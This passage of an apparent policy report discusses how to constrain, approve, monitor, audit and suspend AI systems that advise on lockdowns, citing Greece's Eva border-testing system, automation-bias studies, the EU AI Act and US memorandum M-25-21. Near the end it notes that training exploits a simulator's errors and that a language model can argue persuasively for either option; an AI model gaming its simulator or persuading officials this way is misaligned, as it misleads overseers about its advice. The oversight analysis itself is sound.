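Limits on what a system recommends are much easier to guarantee than limits on what the epidemic does. Eva never exceeded a port's testing budget because it set the number of tests itself. Similarly, a program can delete any action that breaks a rule about the measures, and this guarantee holds however wrong the simulator is.

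A system should also recommend only measures that the government has the legal power to impose. On 1 May 2020, Texas began reopening and Austin had to relax several of its restrictions, regardless of its hospital figures. A system for Austin should therefore not have relied on measures that the state could overrule. Lawyers should approve the list of available actions before training and exclude any restrictions on movement, worship or assembly that the government may not impose. Protecting a right with a penalty in the reward would be a mistake, because the policy would then recommend violating the right whenever the expected benefit was large enough.

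A maximum duration is equally simple to program, for example no more than six weeks of lockdown without a new decision. Limits on how often measures can change are more dangerous, because the barrier condition assumes that the government can adjust them continuously. If the government decides only every ten days, the formula requires no cut when 0.2% of people are infectious, but by the next decision about 1.3% are, which is above the 1% cap. To stay within the cap on that schedule, restrictions would have to start at about 0.16%. Austin kept each stage for at least two weeks, during which unchecked infections in the running example grow about 13-fold. Any proof or test should include the real decision schedule.

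Unequal burdens are easy to overlook because a small total can fall mostly on one group. For example, Duque and colleagues minimised a lockdown total that left out the isolation of high-risk residents after everyone else was released. Their plan assumed that this group, about 547,000 people or a quarter of the population, would keep sheltering until September 2021.

Designers can limit such differences directly. Suppose a system has to impose 20 district-weeks of lockdown across two districts, and a week prevents 100 infections in the first and 95 in the second. Without a limit, the first district gets all 20 weeks. If the difference may not exceed four weeks, the split is 12 and 8, and the lockdowns prevent 1,960 infections instead of 2,000. Many governments would accept that 2% reduction to avoid locking down one district for 20 weeks and the other not at all. They can only make that choice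 if the designers report how much each fairness limit reduces the number of infections prevented.

### When the limits conflict

Limits on hospital patients and deaths both require stricter measures, so a system can satisfy both by choosing the stricter of the two measures they require. Limits on duration, frequency and legal powers restrict those measures, so sooner or later no permitted measure will satisfy every limit. A program without instructions for this case may crash, return its previous answer or break whichever limit it checks last.

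Officials should therefore decide in advance which limit gives way. A reasonable order would be:

| Limit | In a conflict |
|---|---|
| Legal powers | Never gives way |
| Hospital capacity | Gives way only if no lawful measure can protect it |
| Maximum duration | Officials may extend it once, for a fixed period and with published reasons |
| Minimum time between changes | Gives way to tightening, but not to loosening |

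The last row is uneven because tightening a week too early adds a week of restrictions, while tightening a week too late can more than triple the number of infections. A government may reasonably prefer another order, for instance if it considers a long lockdown worse than a short hospital overflow, but it should choose before hospitals are full.

The system also needs a fallback rule simple enough to check by hand. The rule could choose the lawful measure with the lowest estimated chance of exceeding capacity and, if several are within one percentage point of each other, the least strict of them. If the simulator is unavailable, the fallback should be a threshold rule based on hospital admissions alone.

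Officials should see at the same time that the limit may be exceeded, by how many beds and for how long, so that hospitals can prepare. Extra beds may help, but Yang and colleagues note that most temporary hospitals are not equipped for intensive care, so a field hospital with 500 ordinary beds might not raise the intensive care limit.

Designers should test the fallback from the situations in which it will take over, because three hundred runs that start with hospitals under little strain might never trigger it. The runs should start with 90% of intensive-care beds full, infections rising and the lockdown already at its maximum duration. Few policies will pass a "no breach" test from that starting point, and the fallback probably won't either. Designers should instead compare the patient-days of overflow under the fallback with those under the current measures, and the fallback should replace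 those measures only if it allows fewer.

Even a well-tested trigger can respond to the wrong event. Duque and colleagues give the example of an outbreak in one nursing home that pushes hospital admissions over the lockdown threshold while infections are not rising elsewhere. A city could then reasonably delay the lockdown, and they advise treating triggers as guides rather than binding rules. A hard limit should stop the system from recommending a reopening that endangers hospitals, but closing a city should still require a human decision.

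## Who approves, monitors and stops the system

Requiring a person to approve a lockdown protects a city only if that person can recognise a bad recommendation. The evidence on how well people do this is mixed, and little of it comes from public health. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms after seeing a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

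*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a technical fault that made a risk-scoring tool display wrong scores for some calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff followed the tool less often when its score was wrong, probably because they could form their own view of the risk from what the caller had alleged and from the family's records.

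### What an official needs in order to refuse

A minister who sees only a recommendation to lock down cannot compare it with alternatives. An official who reviews it an hour before a press conference can check that the paperwork is complete, but not whether the simulator overstates the effect of lockdowns. Approval then does little more than add a signature and identify someone to hold responsible.

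Greek officials had more information to work with. Bastani and colleagues gave them dashboards showing how many arrivals of each traveller type Eva would test, along with the estimated prevalence and its 95% interval. Nearly every type was a country, so officials could compare the estimates with other data. Officials also chose which laboratories would serve which ports. They could not say how much money detecting one more infection was worth, so the designers showed them networks with 31 to 43 routes and the number of infections each would find. The extra routes would have found very few more infections, and officials chose a network using their knowledge of local conditions, which the optimiser did not have.

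An official also needs estimates that don't change sharply for no visible reason. Gradient boosting cut its estimate by 81% after one invented positive test was added. That estimate had started above 3%, high enough for officials to discuss new travel rules. Designers of any system can run this check before each recommendation by adding one case and seeing what changes. A changed lockdown recommendation isn't necessarily a fault, since a threshold rule also flips when admissions go from 120 to 121, but the official should know that the decision was that close.

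Rare errors are also hard to catch because officials get into the habit of approving. A system that advises every ten days makes about 36 recommendations a year. If 2% of them are bad, there is a 48% chance that the official sees no bad ones all year. Organisers should therefore plant bad recommendations in rehearsals. If an official catches all 14 of 14 planted errors, we can be 95% confident that their catch rate for errors of that kind is above 80%.

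In live use, the official should see the data and the options first, write down a provisional choice, and only then open the recommendation. At this stage it helps to ask, as Brouwer and colleagues suggest, whether even the best case requires substantial action. If a hospital has 200 beds and the best case needs 260, officials can act without settling the argument about the central estimate. Officials should also have to sign any recommendation to change nothing while infections are rising. Otherwise, nobody would be on record as approving the advice most likely to cause a late lockdown.

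### What is binding now

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which are either tied to regulated products or used for a purpose listed in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The list includes assessing the health risk posed by a person entering a country, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, and emergency triage. It has no entry for advice on lockdowns, school closures or other population-wide measures. A system that selects individual travellers for testing could therefore face stricter duties than one that recommends a national lockdown.

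Whether Eva would count as high-risk is debatable. Among the examples in the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a system that uses aggregate data to have everyone on a flight tested is not high-risk, but one that selects people within the group by their individual features is. Eva tested only some travellers of each type and picked them at random, so it matches neither description exactly. In another example, about irregular migration, a system is high-risk if it applies group statistics to named travellers and refers them for checks. Eva did something similar with prevalence and the forms that households filled in, so a successor would probably be covered.

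The European Commission's *Essential Services* classes as high-risk both a system that ranks people for scarce home-care hours and one that checks eligibility while sending out screening invitations. By analogy, a system that scores individuals for vaccination would probably be high-risk. One that recommends an order of age groups to a committee probably would not be, because it does not assess individuals, even though the order then determines when each person gets a dose.

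Human review can also change whether a system is classified as high-risk. In the Commission's examples, a system that helps to position firefighters before a probable wildfire is exempt if it only does preparatory work for human analysts and a commander, who evaluate and confirm the priorities, but a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit stays high-risk. The exemption makes sense if the commander really evaluates the output, and the mammography results are a reason to test whether this happens.

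These examples come from draft guidance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The duties will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, under an amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026. A system already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Deployers will have to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These overseers must be able to interrupt the system, and providers must design it so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. The system must also keep logs automatically.

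Organisations that supply or use AI systems, including any that advise on lockdowns, already have a weaker duty to take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI. The amendment specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

Developers who want to prepare for 2027 have little technical guidance. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. But according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

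In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as health, safety or civil rights. Federal agencies had a year to introduce testing before use, impact assessments, continuing monitoring, operator training and human oversight for these systems, and must stop using any that do not comply unless they obtain a waiver. A system that advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on lockdowns would probably count as high-impact, although the agency could argue that its officials weigh so much other evidence that the output is not a principal basis for their decisions. The memorandum does not bind states and cities, which ordered the American lockdowns, so it would not have covered Austin's alert system.

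The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a description of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The government imposed this requirement on itself without an Act of Parliament. A department can comply by describing a tool accurately, even if the tool works badly.

The World Health Organization only issues recommendations on AI in health. Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) advises that humans remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, the type behind current chatbots, warns about over-reliance and calls for independent audits after release when such a model is used on a large scale.

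| Text | Would it apply to advice on a national lockdown? | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No, on the current list | Binding from December 2027 for listed uses |
| EU AI Act, staff understanding of AI | Yes | Binding |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Probably, but only at federal agencies | Binding on agencies, with waivers |
| UK transparency standard | Probably, in central government | Mandatory by government decision |
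| WHO guidance | Yes | Recommendation |
| EPIFORGE reporting checklist | Only to the forecasts behind it | Recommendation |

*Recommended reporting guidelines for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) sets out EPIFORGE, a 19-item checklist for published epidemic forecasts. Researchers who follow it state whether they made a forecast in real time or afterwards, document their data and assumptions, share code, compare the model with a benchmark, and explain the uncertainty in plain language. These items would have exposed several of the weak comparisons in studies of learned policies. But because the checklist is for forecasts, a paper could meet all 19 items without stating the system's reward or the actions it could choose. Journals and governments should require both for a learned policy, along with the result of a tuned threshold rule for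 comparison.

The gap in European law matters most because the duties for high-risk systems don't cover the decision that affects the most people. A government can write the same duties into its contract with the developer without waiting for the EU to change the law. The contract can also require the system to pass the tests before use.

### Checks while the system is running

Faulty data are the most likely reason for a good policy to give bad advice, and data tend to be worst when cases are rising. Brouwer and colleagues leave out the latest week of case data when they fit their models because late reporting makes it incomplete. They also warn that delays lengthen when there are more cases than health department staff can process. These delays can make a growing epidemic look as if it is levelling off.

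Comparing two sources of data catches some of this. For Michigan in mid-November 2020, Brouwer and colleagues projected 6,600 reported cases and 400 hospital admissions a day, or about six admissions per 100 cases. Suppose reported cases then halved within days while admissions stayed at 400. The ratio would double to about 12 per 100, and a laboratory backlog would be a more likely explanation than the virus becoming twice as severe. A policy that uses only case counts might recommend reopening. The monitoring software should hold that recommendation until someone has checked with the laboratories.

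Forecasts also need to be checked against outcomes. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes free software for collecting forecasts from many teams. Nearly two dozen forecasting hubs use it, including some that the American and European disease-control agencies host or rely on. Each team submits one file per model per round, the software checks the file against the hub's rules, and analysts can score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. In the CDC's influenza project, teams have typically submitted forecasts every week from October to May. A learned policy's developers could submit its forecasts this way too, which would give them a dated public record and a comparison with other models with little extra work.

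The automatic checks in these hubs mainly concern format. A correctly formatted forecast of zero admissions in January could pass unless the hub adds its own test for implausible values, which the software allows. Kerr and colleagues also note that one person can fill several roles, such as building a model and administering the hub. That is convenient for research, but the developers of a learned policy should not keep the record that others will use to judge it. Results from a private hub on the developers' own computers also should not count as evidence of past performance.

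When the software withholds one recommendation, the system can give advice again the next day. A suspension lasts until someone has found the cause and an independent team has checked the repair.

| Event | Who should report it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cases and admissions suddenly disagree | Monitoring software | Hold back the day's advice |
| A new variant passes the agreed share of infections | Sequencing laboratory | Suspend until the policy passes its simulator tests with the variant included |
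| An auditor reruns a logged recommendation and gets a different one | Auditor | Suspend, and recheck all advice since the last successful rerun |
| Developers change the reward, the simulator or the trained policy | Developers | Treat it as a new system and repeat the tests |
| Officials miss planted errors in a rehearsal | Organisers of the rehearsal | Allow only shadow runs until reviewers pass |

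The third check depends on good logs. Each entry should contain the data exactly as they arrived, the version of every program, the recommendation and the alternatives, the official's provisional choice, and the final decision with its reasons. With 36 recommendations a year, an auditor can rerun all of them. The auditor should have no financial interest in the system and should publish the results, including any failure to reproduce a recommendation. Developers must also preserve the computing environment, or the reruns may not match the original recommendations.

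One named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should be able to suspend the system without asking the developers or a minister. Restarting it should take a second signature. Suspension should be easier than restarting because an unnecessary suspension usually does little harm. If a system advises every ten days, a one-day pause may change nothing, and a simple fallback rule covers a longer one. Even at the Greek border, where Eva made new choices every night, replacing it with random testing for a day in peak season would have lost a little under half of that day's detections. The person should also have written protection from blame for a false alarm, or they will hesitate when the system needs to be suspended.

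Suspending the advice, like letting it expire, should leave existing measures in place until officials decide otherwise.

### When the adviser is a language model

An official can ask a general-purpose language model whether to close schools and get a fluent answer in seconds. Nobody has specified a reward for that answer or fixed the list of possible actions, and the answer may change if the official rewords the question or the company updates the model.

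Some uses of language models avoid this problem because their final product can be tested by ordinary methods. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. The system produced 14 programs that forecast US COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the CDC's combined forecast. The test was retrospective, and a search through many programs will favour some that happened to suit the test period. But each program is fixed code, so other teams can read it, freeze it and enter it in a forecasting hub before the outcomes are known.

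*Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapted a language model to predict whether COVID-19 hospital admissions in each US state would rise or fall. The model uses numbers, written descriptions of government measures and information about variants. Because it chooses from a short list of trends, analysts can count how often it is right. EpiWorld's language model, which recommends measures, also chooses from a short list, so its recommendations could be run through two simulators.

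An open-ended chatbot takes more work to evaluate because evaluators first have to fix everything that affects its answers: the model version, the instructions, the data it receives, any tools it can use, and a list of permitted actions. They can then run it through simulators like any other policy, but they should ask each question many times because its answers may vary. If it recommends lockdown in 14 of 20 runs, the advice should include that figure, with a warning that the 70% measures only the model's consistency, not whether a lockdown is right.

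Evaluators can also look for the missing reward by offering the model choices between two plans. Plan A again leads to 1,000 deaths and 20 weeks of restrictions. Plan B leads to 8 weeks of restrictions, and the evaluators vary its number of deaths. If the model chooses B at 2,200 deaths but A when B would lead to 5,800, it is acting as if avoiding a week of restrictions were worth between 100 and 400 deaths. More questions would narrow the range. If the implied figure moves from 120 to 300 when the evaluators mention schools before deaths, the model isn't weighing restrictions against deaths consistently, and officials should not let it choose between the plans.

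Tests on past outbreaks are much weaker for language models. A model trained on articles from 2022 has information about how the Omicron wave ended, and hiding the dates may not help if the model can identify the wave from the pattern of the figures. Invented diseases in unfamiliar simulators are a better test, and a shadow run is better still, because next month's admissions can't be in the training data.

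These safeguards do not cover an adviser who pastes a chatbot's answer into a briefing. Governments should require every briefing on epidemic measures to disclose any use of a chatbot, and a named person should trace each number to a dataset or a simulator run. A model's explanation of its own answer cannot replace this check, because the model can argue persuasively for either option.

### The bar that human-built models met in 2020

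Governments could reasonably require no more of learned policies than they required of the models that advised them in 2020. Outsiders had not checked Report 9's code before the first lockdown, and the typical model in the later American scenario projections was badly overconfident. A learned policy could fail a much stricter test than those models faced and still give better advice than they did, so rejecting it would leave ministers with worse advice.

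At a growth rate of 0.2 per day, infections rise 16-fold during a two-week approval process. But ministers would still have a threshold rule, human-built models and their own advisers during those two weeks, so the harm from the delay is only the difference between the results of acting on that advice and the results of using the learned policy. If the threshold rule and the learned policy both recommend a lockdown on the first day, waiting for approval does no harm.

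There are also good reasons for a higher bar. Training exploits a simulator's errors, and a direct recommendation skips most of the discussion that SAGE's advice went through. Widespread use of one system would add the risk of many countries making the same mistake at once. Suppose 20 countries each rely on their own model, and each model independently has a 10% chance of a serious error. On average, two countries get bad advice, and the other 18 provide a comparison that may reveal the mistake. If all 20 share one system with the same 10% chance of error, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that every country gets bad advice at the same time.

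Approving a system before an epidemic removes most of the conflict between reviewing it quickly and reviewing it strictly. European regulators did this for influenza vaccines by assessing "mock-up" vaccines made with a different strain. Manufacturers could later substitute the pandemic strain and go through a much shorter review. Systems approved in advance still need monitoring once they are in use. Pandemrix, a vaccine that reached the public this way in 2009, was later linked to narcolepsy, a sleep disorder.

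Regulators could approve a learned policy for a stated range of diseases, for example respiratory infections with R between 1.5 and 4 and an incubation period of 2 to 10 days. In an emergency, they would only have to check that the estimates for the new disease fall within that range and that the data feeds work. If that takes two days, infections grow by about 50%. The policy would need new tests for a disease outside the range, and until those are done, ministers should see its output only as an unapproved second opinion.

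The guarantees required of a model should depend on what someone claims for it, regardless of who or what built it. Any model whose forecasts reach ministers should have published code and a scored record, which would have improved many of the models used in 2020. A claim that one action beats the alternatives must also be tested in unseen simulators and against a tuned threshold rule. A lockdown rule that a university team works out by hand and recommends should face the same tests.
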